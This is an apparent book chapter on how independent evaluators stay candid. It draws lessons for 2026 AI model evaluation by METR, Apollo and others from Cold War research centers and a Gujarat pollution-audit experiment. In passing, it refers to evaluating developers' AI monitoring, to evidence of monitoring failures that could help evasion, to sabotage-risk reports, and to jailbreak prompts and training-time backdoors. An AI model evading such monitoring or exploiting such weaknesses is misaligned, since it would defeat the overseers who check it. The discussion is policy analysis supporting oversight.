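Classification is a separate process, enforced by criminal penalties. A center cannot declassify its own findings, however important it thinks they are. It can sometimes write an unclassified version, but readers then have to trust that the omitted evidence supports the same conclusion.

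Congress can partly get around a sponsor's control over publication. When it wants an outside judgment of a program, it often passes a law requiring the department to hire a research center and send the results to the relevant committees. These laws commonly call for an unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary, and the department may add its comments. In the F-22 case, the Institute for Defense Analyses delivered its study of the three-year contract to Congress one day before the Air Force sent its own justification, so lawmakers could read both the analysis and how the Air Force used it.

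A sponsor has less power to block a study that must go to Congress, because people outside the department know the study exists and when it is due. But sending it to Congress doesn't give outside experts the data, and a committee with access to a classified annex has few staff who could rerun a cost model or check a physicist's measurements.

### What secrecy does to outside checking

The dispute over Livermore's X-ray laser stayed largely inside the government for almost four years after Edward Teller's first disputed letter. Most physicists could not examine the test results because they were secret, so the people best placed to correct Teller were colleagues who depended on the same laboratory and program.

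The American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, found a better way to judge laser and particle-beam weapons in general. It assembled a panel that could see classified material and write a public report. The panel concluded that even in the best circumstances, the government would need a decade or more of intensive research before it could make an informed decision about such weapons. The panel finished its work in September 1986, but the government's security review delayed the report until April 1987, so Congress and the public argued about missile defense without it for about seven months.

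A government review of a report on nuclear-powered lasers was bound to take some time. But an outsider cannot tell whether such a review is careful or just convenient for the government, especially when the reviewing department also runs the program.

### The Pentagon Papers and RAND

The most famous release of a secret study was a leak from RAND. In 1967 Robert McNamara ordered a history of American decisions about Vietnam. The history, finished in early 1969, filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. It was a Defense Department study, but some RAND analysts worked on it and RAND held copies.

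Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had contributed to the history, began secretly photocopying it in October 1969. Anthony Russo, who helped him, had earlier worked on RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners. The New York Times began publishing excerpts on June 13, 1971. The government obtained court orders to stop publication, but on June 30 the Supreme Court allowed the newspapers to resume.

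Defense Secretary Melvin Laird quickly ordered the Air Force to take control of the classified documents in RAND's offices. RAND's president by then was Henry Rowen, who had worked on the bomber-base study and had been a friend and supporter of Ellsberg. He resigned before the end of the year.

The sponsor reacted this way because research centers depend on officials trusting them with secrets, and one employee had shown that RAND could not guarantee it would keep them. Losing custody of the documents threatened nearly all of RAND's defense work, including studies unrelated to Vietnam. RAND kept its Air Force contract, but anyone running a research center could see that an unauthorized disclosure was far more dangerous than an unwelcome finding.

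The episode also casts doubt on the judgments of people who decide what must stay secret. Erwin Griswold, the government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, had argued that publication would do grave harm. In 1989 he wrote in the Washington Post that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. He thought officials classified far too much, mainly to avoid embarrassment. His change of mind is a reason to have someone other than a secret's owner judge whether it should stay secret, though it doesn't show that every secret at RAND was harmless.

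### Promises and negotiations in 2026

AI developers face the same conflict between giving evaluators access and protecting secrets. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies privately sought significant control over publication.

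The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the second rule had applied to whole organizations, METR could not have worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would have lost one of the few groups able to compare them.

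*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, however, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, describes the arrangement as one that Anthropic could not veto.

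The two companies' published or reported terms differ from the 1936 letter mainly in what the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts.

| Arrangement | Can the company stop a report? | What can it remove? | Can the evaluator describe the gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saranac, 1936 | Yes | Anything | No right to do so in the agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Sensitive non-public information | Yes |
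| Newer evaluators at Anthropic | Yes, by withholding approval | Not published | Not published |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo's terms mention no veto | Confidential information | Yes |

The companies' terms are clearly better than Saranac's, but they are new, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

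### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. These reasons deserve different treatment, because hiding instructions for an attack generally benefits readers, while hiding a training method mainly benefits the company. Anthropic could reply that if rivals copied the method, they would speed up a race it considers dangerous.

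METR's experience shows that a company's formal right to redact is a poor guide to how much it cuts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication, but the cuts seem to have been modest. Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, listed them in an online comment: some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought such a review was reasonable for a post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

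The four developers that METR studied in early 2026 had less control over what was published. Each received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR made public, but had "no editorial control," according to an announcement by METR (2026). METR stated in the published version that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

In November, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic had no more formal power over publication than OpenAI had in the GPT-5 evaluation, when OpenAI could block a whole post, but the subject was different. A study of how quickly a company is improving its models consists largely of trade secrets, while few are needed to study whether a model can complete a set of tasks. One person with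 knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. If a company can also redact the description of a redaction, readers may learn that something is missing but not what kind of information it is.

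METR's earlier work offers a partial remedy. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. Such a review tells readers whether a company is using secrecy honestly, which they could not find out themselves. No comparable outside reader reviewed the Pentagon's classification of the Vietnam history.

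### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access let METR see how a company's wording changed between its private and public reports. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

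METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two." The public wording was accurate, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the case differs from Saranac, where an unwelcome finding was deleted. But most readers would have taken "less than two" to mean that the company was well below the threshold.

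This probably would not have become public if METR had been unable to read or discuss the private version. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison from METR's review but did not. The example suggests that an evaluator's right to correct a company's public wording can be as useful as its right to publish its own measurements, because more people read the company's summary.

### Approval rights over newer evaluators

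Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. According to Stan, it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A firm that has just begun to study a complicated system will make mistakes, and a developer can catch many of them before publication. But Anthropic could catch them just as well with a right to comment, and a right of approval adds only the power to overrule the evaluator when they disagree. With a right to comment, Anthropic could point out an error, the evaluator could decide whether to correct it, and Anthropic could publish a reply if they still disagreed.

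The terms matter for Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September and is paying for the evaluation. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic would sponsor the work, be the subject of it and approve the reports, as the asbestos companies did at Saranac. There is no sign that Anthropic has suppressed any of Faculty's findings, and Faculty has a reputation to protect. Even so, readers should give its reports less weight than METR's until Anthropic gives up the right of approval or sets a date for doing so.

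### OpenAI's redactions, attestations and delays

OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. That leaves open who decides whether a cut is large, since removing a single number can matter more than removing ten pages.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is more precise. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detection. Each report will cover Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable," as Apollo put it (quoted by Mowshowitz). Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

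The ban on cutting findings just because they are unfavorable would have helped Gardner, but it is hard to enforce. Evidence of a serious failure in OpenAI's monitoring would be both unfavorable and confidential, since it could help someone evade the monitoring. OpenAI could remove it without lying about its reasons. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a cut is the stronger protection because it works whatever the motive was.

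Apollo accepted an unusual restriction that bars it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in June. Apollo could report this if the monitoring records showed the gap or if OpenAI confirmed it in writing. Otherwise, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

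The rule has advantages. Employees can be mistaken, and a written attestation is better evidence than a casual remark. A company also risks more by signing a false statement than by letting an employee's vague answer stand. But the rule gives OpenAI some control over whether an evaluator can publish what employees say, which is the kind of evidence that most often reveals what the documents leave out. In the dispute over the X-ray laser, much of the evidence came from Roy Woodruff's account of conversations and unsent letters. Under a rule like Apollo's, an evaluator could have used his drafts, but would have needed Livermore's confirmation to publish much of the rest.

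A fairer version would let Apollo publish an employee's claim with a note that OpenAI disputes it or will not confirm it. OpenAI might object that employees would be less willing to talk, or that one careless remark could become a headline. Apollo could partly address these objections by reporting only claims that two employees had made separately.

OpenAI can also request delays in publication, according to its announcement of the four assessments. A short delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a security flaw that OpenAI needs time to fix, and security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to fix such flaws. Delays are more worrying when a report covers a model that OpenAI is about to release. A two-month delay could then make a warning too late to be useful, as the seven-month review of the physicists' report nearly did. Evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing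 on a maximum delay in advance and reserving the right to announce, on the original publication date, that a finished report exists.

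## Who checks the independent body

An evaluator with full control over its reports can still be wrong, overpriced or no longer needed. Independence keeps anyone with a stake in a finding from changing it, but an evaluator is accountable only if it has to answer to someone for the quality and cost of its work, and for whether the work still has a purpose.

Independence and accountability conflict because anyone who can punish poor work can usually punish unwelcome work too. If the Air Force had cut RAND's funding over the B-70, it could have said the analysis was weak. But an organization protected from punishment can still be wrong. Livermore's scientists had considerable freedom to promote the X-ray laser, and they probably gave the government an overly optimistic picture of it for years.

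### The sponsor's review

The main check on a federal research center is its sponsor, which must review the center before each renewal of up to five years. The 1990s version of the rule, reprinted in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* (England, 1997), required the sponsor to ask whether it still needed the work the center was created to do and whether anyone else could do it. The sponsor also had to assess how well the center worked, whether its managers controlled costs, and whether it still qualified as a federal research center. The head of the agency then decided whether to keep sponsoring the center.

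The sponsor must also employ enough experts to judge the center's work. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because agencies created many of the centers to get expertise they could not hire. Judging a missile design takes fewer engineers than producing one, but an agency that relies on a center for decades may lose even those few engineers.

A more basic weakness of the review is that the sponsor has to assess whether the center has stayed objective and independent, so the Air Force judges whether RAND is independent of the Air Force. Sponsors are poor judges of a center's independence from them, though they can probably judge its independence from industry well, since they suffer if a manufacturer influences the advice.

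Outsiders also check the centers. The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines what the Pentagon's centers charge, and inspectors general, congressional committees and GAO occasionally investigate. Most of these investigators don't use the centers' studies, so they have less reason to protect the relationship.

### What auditors found in the 1990s

Gallo recounts that in 1992 a Senate subcommittee concluded that an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" of financial controls over the centers had contributed to the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) reports that auditors were examining some centers' overhead costs several years late. Several audits repeated earlier objections that apparently nobody had resolved. The audit agency blamed a staff shortage and had reduced the backlog by 1995.

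The subcommittee also questioned the fees that centers receive on top of their costs. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the centers had spent $43 million of their $46.9 million in fees for fiscal 1992 on things that fees should not have covered. This was mostly an accounting error, because most of the $43 million paid for independent research that the centers should have charged to overhead.

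Other spending is harder to excuse. Auditors considered only 11% of MITRE's fee spending in fiscal 1993 ordinary and necessary for running the center. MITRE had paid for lavish entertainment and for officers' personal expenses. At Aerospace, the cost of executive salaries rose 78% in three years, partly because the number of executives grew from 22 to 32. These cases show that an organization without shareholders can still spend money on its own managers and that its sponsor may not stop it, though they don't show that either center gave bad advice.

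GAO's 1996 review also examined how the Pentagon protected the centers' objectivity. The Pentagon considered the risk of abuse low and let each sponsor choose its own safeguards, so the safeguards varied. The Center for Naval Analyses required every employee to file a conflict-of-interest statement each year, while MITRE's agreement with the Pentagon contained only a general promise to avoid conflicts.

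In fiscal 1993 the centers' 141 trustees had affiliations with 447 companies, and 51 of those affiliations were with companies among the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors. Congress had barred trustees from serving on the boards of companies with defense contracts unless the center had a conflict-of-interest policy that the Pentagon had approved. By 1994 every operator had such a policy and every trustee had disclosed their affiliations. But at nine of the ten centers the inspector general examined, the government's contracting officer didn't know what those affiliations were.

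The required disclosure forms were therefore filed, but the information in them did not reach the officials who managed the contracts. The Institute for Defense Analyses had a similar problem ten years later with the disclosures of its president, Dennis Blair.

### The dispute over competition

Congress then asked for a broader review from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. Its report, *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995), found that people trusted the centers' work but not the Pentagon's management of them. Companies suspected that the department was giving the centers work that others could do, and could not see how it made those decisions. The board recommended keeping the centers and setting up a standing panel of outsiders to review how the department used the centers.

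The department created the panel, with Gordon England as its chairman. Its first report, in January 1997, went much further than the department wanted. Its members unanimously recommended limiting the study centers and systems engineering centers to research that nobody else could do, and opening the rest of their work to competition. They also recommended that the department close any center left with too little work to sustain it.

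The panel's best evidence came from the renewal reviews. Only the Air Force's review of Aerospace considered specific alternatives, and even that review didn't compare their cost and performance. Some reviews rejected other organizations because they lacked the center's long relationship with the sponsor, which no newcomer could have. GAO had judged the reviews more favorably a few months earlier, finding extensive analysis in them, but it too noted that they contained no formal market surveys.

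England's panel also found that one Pentagon office both sponsored two centers and oversaw the management of all eleven. The office had to check more than 300 of its own centers' task orders a year while setting the rules for everyone else.

Senior Pentagon officials who used the centers objected strongly. The Air Force's vice chief of staff and its head of acquisition urged the department to ignore the recommendations and disband the panel. Paul Kaminski, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, wrote in April 1997 that the panel had exceeded its mandate and proposed "radical solutions to problems that don't exist." He argued that a center didn't have to be the only possible source of an analysis, as long as nobody else could do it as effectively.

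Kaminski was right about the rule, which requires only that existing sources cannot meet the need "as effectively." His example is also good evidence that separation had value. When Aerospace proposed merging with SAIC, a commercial contractor, the Air Force considered opening some of Aerospace's work to competition. By Kaminski's account, companies that had shared their secrets with Aerospace opposed the merger because they feared conflicts of interest, even though some of them might have won part of that work.

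But Kaminski did not answer the panel's criticism of the reviews. The first reason he gave for having centers was their long relationship with sponsors, and the panel had complained that sponsors were using that relationship to avoid considering anyone else. The objectors were also satisfied clients of the centers. Their experience was good evidence that the work was useful, but a client who has never tried an alternative can't say whether it would have been better or cheaper.

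The panel had weaknesses of its own. It could not get audited figures to compare the centers' costs with companies', so it never showed that competition would save money. It also relied partly on McKinsey and Perot Systems, which sell consulting and computer services, for testimony that companies like theirs could maintain similar relationships with clients.

The Defense Science Board handled the disagreement well. It published the panel's report with Kaminski's memorandum attached and encouraged readers to consider both, so the Pentagon could respond to the panel's criticism without changing the report.

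### Asking the clients

Sponsors now examine alternatives more carefully than they did in 1997. According to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor convened a panel of independent experts, and the Navy hired an outside firm to look for alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses. The firm narrowed 1,645 candidates to 21. The Navy agreed that each of the 21 had the required skills in its own field, but kept the existing center because no other organization had all the required skills.

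That reasoning makes the search a less demanding test than it looks. An organization with exactly the mix of skills the Navy needs is unlikely to exist unless it was built for the Navy. It would have been fairer to ask whether three or four of the 21 could have shared the work, and what the Navy would have lost by dividing it.

Between renewals, sponsors judge the centers mainly by asking their clients. In 2022, the sponsors of nine of the Pentagon's ten centers used surveys or similar tools to ask about things like timeliness, innovation and the "working relationship." Sponsors of six centers told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness, because a study's influence may not appear for years.

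The Pentagon's research office oversees all ten centers, but it was guaranteed performance information only at the five-year review. It saw these yearly assessments only if sponsors chose to share them. Some sponsors had resisted its requests for other data, such as spending on individual projects. The department agreed to change its policy, but as of June 2025 the revision was still under review and GAO listed its recommendation as open.

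Even with full information, the research office would not be a fully independent overseer, because the part of the office that sets policy for all the centers also represents the sponsor of three of them, including Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's defense center. England's panel had criticized the same arrangement 25 years earlier, when it was in a different office.

The Department of Homeland Security relied on surveys even more heavily. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) examined two of the department's centers, one for systems engineering and one for operational analysis. The office that manages them asks the official in charge of each project to rate the center when the project ends. The response rate fell from 100% in fiscal 2019 to 43% in fiscal 2023 for the operational analysis center, and from 83% in fiscal 2021 to 46% in fiscal 2023 for the systems engineering center.

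The systems engineering center's 46% response rate came from 23 replies for 50 projects. If all 23 were favorable, the share of projects with satisfied clients could have been anywhere from 46% to 100%. Federal guidelines suggest checking whether missing answers could bias a survey when the response rate is likely to be below 80%. The managing office had not done this, and told GAO that its staff already knew from experience why people didn't reply. But an official who was too busy to reply could have been either satisfied or dissatisfied with the work.

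The office had also stopped systematically analyzing the written comments, which could have explained the low scores. For the five-year reviews, the centers themselves supplied 12 to 14 examples of their work, chosen to show their skills. GAO suggested that the office also ask for disappointing projects, or pick projects at random.

"Objectivity and independence" is one of the 11 qualities that the Homeland Security survey covers. Relying on clients to judge it would be a problem even if every client responded. An official who wanted support for a program might honestly rate a critical study as biased, and would probably see a favorable one as objective. Client surveys are a good way to find late reports and poor communication, but using them to test independence could reward a center for agreeing with its clients.

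Homeland Security accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists every one as open. In one, GAO recommended that the department check proposed projects against research its own agencies were already funding. Instead, a contract the department awarded in January 2026 requires one of the centers to look for redundant projects. The center could find some, but each one it found would be a reason to give it less work.

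### When supervision becomes management

The Department of Energy has faced the opposite complaint. Gallo reports that in 2013 three think tanks, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that the department was micromanaging its laboratories. They wrote that officials approved and rechecked decisions that research teams should have made, and that the department employed hundreds of people on site to supervise the laboratories. They wanted the government to set the goals, let the laboratories decide how to meet them, and punish a laboratory that failed without imposing new rules on the others.

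The complaint deserves some weight because both liberal and conservative organizations made it. Besides adding delay and cost, requiring an official to approve each step of a study gives that official many chances to steer it without rejecting a finding.

But the department had reasons to watch closely. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months after it mishandled classified data and a laser accident partially blinded a student. The closure cost $370 million. In 2016 an investigation found that the laboratory had mishandled hazardous waste. GAO has considered the department's contract management a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s, although it later narrowed the warning to two parts of the department.

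These accidents justify inspecting how a laboratory handles lasers, waste and secrets, but not having an official approve a research team's routine decisions. Strict safety rules are compatible with scientific freedom, because an inspector who checks whether a laser has a safety lock doesn't influence what the experiment finds.

Since 2002, the department has tried to reduce its direct supervision of the laboratories by relying more on their own systems for finding problems. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on government management, warned in 2013 that these systems varied in quality and that the department needed to verify that they worked.

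A sponsor can oversee a center too much in some ways and too little in others. England's panel thought the Pentagon's renewal reviews were too general, but it also found that generals and senior civil servants were spending too much time authorizing studies and meeting to discuss their progress. The Pentagon was supervising the work closely without testing whether it still needed the center. Having a second team redo a few finished studies each year would have been a better use of the same effort. GAO partly did this when its own analysis of the F-22 contract conflicted with the Institute for Defense Analyses' conclusions.

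### Who checks the AI evaluators

AI evaluators have little of this oversight. Their main checks are disclosure checklists they fill in themselves, attempts by others to repeat their tests, and public criticism.

| What needs checking | Federal research center | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | Client surveys and occasional second studies | Repeated tests where the model is public, and outside criticism |
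| Costs | Government auditors | Its board, and its donors or investors |
| Continued need | The sponsor's review, at least every five years | Funders' decisions to keep paying |
| Conflicts of interest | Sponsor-approved policies and occasional investigations | Its own disclosures and critics who examine them |

Like the Pentagon's trustee disclosures in 1994, a complete checklist is useful only if somebody compares it with the facts. Joe Bak-Coleman did this informally, as an outsider, when he compared METR's and Transluce's disclosures with people's earlier jobs. His check was useful, but he had no power to question staff or demand records. The inspector general who investigated Dennis Blair could obtain testimony and read the institute's internal disclosure forms.

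It is unclear whether any outside body has used an evaluator's internal records to audit its methods or its compliance with its own rules. SE Gyges has proposed that METR hire an accounting firm, which would check METR's conflicts of interest but not its science.

Repeating an evaluation is a better test of the science, and it works well when the model is public and the evaluator publishes its methods. Embedded evaluation makes this harder. Outsiders can't repeat METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress, for example, because they lack the data. Anthropic can check the work, but it has more reason to point out errors that make it look bad than errors in its favor.

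A second evaluator could check the unredacted study under the same promise of confidentiality. It could recalculate the main estimate, read a sample of the interview notes, and say whether the conclusions follow from the redacted evidence, all without repeating the eleven weeks of work. Anthropic might object to sharing its secrets with another organization, but it has already said it works with several evaluators.

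The request by Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee for the unredacted study is the closest parallel to a congressional investigation of a federal center. The committee has a public mandate and doesn't depend on METR or Anthropic. It probably has few staff who could check the analysis, so it would need expert advisers to learn much from the study.

Funders provide some accountability too. A donor who thinks an evaluator's work is poor can stop giving, but no rule like the federal one requires the donor to review the work first or consider who else could do it. Like the Pentagon's clients, donors may also be most satisfied with evaluators whose findings confirm what they already believe.

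Any outside check, including the accreditation some people propose, should be small enough for the evaluators to manage. A Pentagon-style system of approvals and progress meetings could occupy much of METR's small staff. An auditor could instead visit once a year, compare the staff's disclosures with the list of evaluations, and examine one or two finished evaluations in detail. The auditor should choose these at random, since an evaluator that picks its own examples will probably pick its best, as the Homeland Security centers did.

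## Whether the research-center model would work for AI evaluation

The argument for building an AI evaluator like an FFRDC has three premises:

1. The centers gave the government useful and candid judgments.
2. Their structure helped make those judgments candid.
3. Someone could reproduce that structure for AI evaluation.

If all three hold, an AI evaluator with the same structure would probably be useful and candid too. The historical record gives some support to the claims about the centers. Reproducing their structure is harder, mainly because AI developers control access to their models.

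### How candid the centers were

RAND's advice to its sponsor, the Air Force, on overseas bases and the B-70 is the best evidence of candor. Both decisions were very expensive, and the Air Force had hoped for different advice on each.

These cases may not be typical. Much of what the centers wrote is still secret, and outsiders tend to hear about a study only when people fought over it. The Institute for Defense Analyses alone did about 300 studies a year in the mid-2000s, so the few episodes that historians have reconstructed cover a tiny share of the centers' work. Some of those episodes went badly, such as Leon Gouré's optimistic briefings on Viet Cong morale.

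But centers may have been more candid in secret studies than in public ones, because an agency has more reason to keep quiet about a study that embarrassed it than about one that praised its plans. The argument also requires only that the centers were more candid than whoever the agency would have hired instead, which no one seems to have measured. Historians could start by drawing a random sample of declassified studies, finding out what each sponsor wanted beforehand, and counting how often the center disagreed. For now, we know that a center can contradict its sponsor and survive, but not how often centers do so.

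### Structure, or a customer who needed the truth

Manufacturers trusted the Aerospace Corporation with their secrets because it had nothing to sell. This is good evidence that the centers' structure gave them access to such information, but weaker evidence that it made them candid with the government.

A skeptic could argue that the centers were candid because their customers needed the truth, rather than because of how the centers were structured. An air force that buys a missile has to fire it one day, and suffers if it doesn't work. Perhaps an ordinary contractor would have done about as well.

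If so, the research-center model would transfer badly to AI evaluation. A developer wants to know whether its AI model writes faulty code, because customers would notice and leave. It has less reason to want to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and delaying its release could let a competitor get ahead.

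The B-70 case doesn't settle the question, because Robert McNamara's office, another powerful customer, wanted the answer RAND gave. The centers' history isn't enough to separate the two explanations, because every center had both the special structure and a government customer. An experiment on pollution auditors in India comes closer to separating them, because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives and observed the same auditors under both the old and new rules.

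### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visit each factory three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors. The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could decertify auditors who cheated, and did not let a firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

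*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a third-party audit system that was largely corrupt. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a new set of rules. Their sample was all 473 factories they identified as eligible in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 of them under the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

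- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

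Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors at these factories had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. The gap between reported and actual pollution was especially wide for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

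Average pollution from the factories also fell under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly.

The most useful evidence for the argument about structure comes from audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, as 15 of the 34 did in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Their training and character could not explain the difference, so the incentives probably did.

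The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Re-checks do less good if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired, and a factory can undo the effect of central payment by bribing the auditor if nobody re-checks the work. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had a separate benefit.

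The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, doubling government inspections at some factories from about two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the experiment's funder, gives preliminary results. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, probably because a citation was still several steps away from a penalty.

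### What carries over to AI

Some AI companies are about to adopt an arrangement much like Gujarat's old one. Six of them signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Accord is nonbinding, but on December 3 company leaders and the heads of the Trump administration's AI task force set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

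Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about qualifications, but the Accord does omit these rules. Desai suggests accreditation as one remedy, but it would not be enough alone, because Gujarat's dishonest auditors also had certificates.

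Of the Gujarat scheme's features, central payment carries over most easily. It would change little for METR and Transluce, which don't charge developers, but a lot for the auditors that companies now have to hire.

Random assignment is harder to apply to AI evaluation. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that all took the same measurements, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialized. A lottery among all of them could waste an interpretability company's skills on testing a developer's office security. A lottery could still work within any specialty that had at least three or four qualified evaluators.

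Re-checks would work for some AI evaluations. A second evaluator can repeat a hacking test on the same version of a model, much as an engineering college can take another water sample from the same pipe. But a second measurement can't settle whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, so nobody could pay evaluators for accuracy on the questions that matter most.

AI evaluations would also need a higher rate of re-checking. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one is re-checked is about 89%. If an AI evaluator publishes two big assessments a year and falsifies both, the chance at the same rate is only 36%. With so few assessments, a second team could reasonably re-check all the important ones.

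The regulator would be the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off, so honest reports had consequences. The Accord has no comparable penalty. Better incentives would probably also bring smaller gains in AI, because Gujarat's auditors were selling false reports and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar.

### Access and pay

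The government can still create new research centers. The federal standards agency, NIST, announced its plan for a cybersecurity center in April 2013 and in September 2014 chose MITRE to run it. Lawyers could also draft terms that give an AI evaluator the usual features of a center, including a separate operator, limits on other business and a five-year agreement.

Terms giving an AI evaluator access to models would be harder to draft, because the evaluator has no customer like the Air Force backing it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models.

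The government could require audits of the AI systems it buys, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would help, but AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, so a developer could turn down a government contract to avoid an audit. A missile maker had no comparable choice of customers. An AI center would probably need a law that gave it access whether or not the developer wanted government business.

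Pay is the other obstacle. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the salary cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a paper from the policy group Federation of American Scientists.

A privately run center could pay more than the civil service, which was one of the main reasons for creating the centers in the 1940s. It could also offer freedom to publish. The Federation notes that many leading researchers in industry have sought university posts despite much lower salaries. An evaluator needs only some of the best people, so these advantages could be enough to staff a small center, but they are less likely to be enough for a large one.

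### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation wrote its proposal in response to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Under the proposal, the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, would sponsor a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory.

The laboratory would develop tests that predict how models behave in real use and turn those tests into technical standards. It would look for security flaws, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or hidden weaknesses an attacker planted during training. It would evaluate foreign models, respond quickly to urgent developments, and advise on which models and hardware might need export controls.

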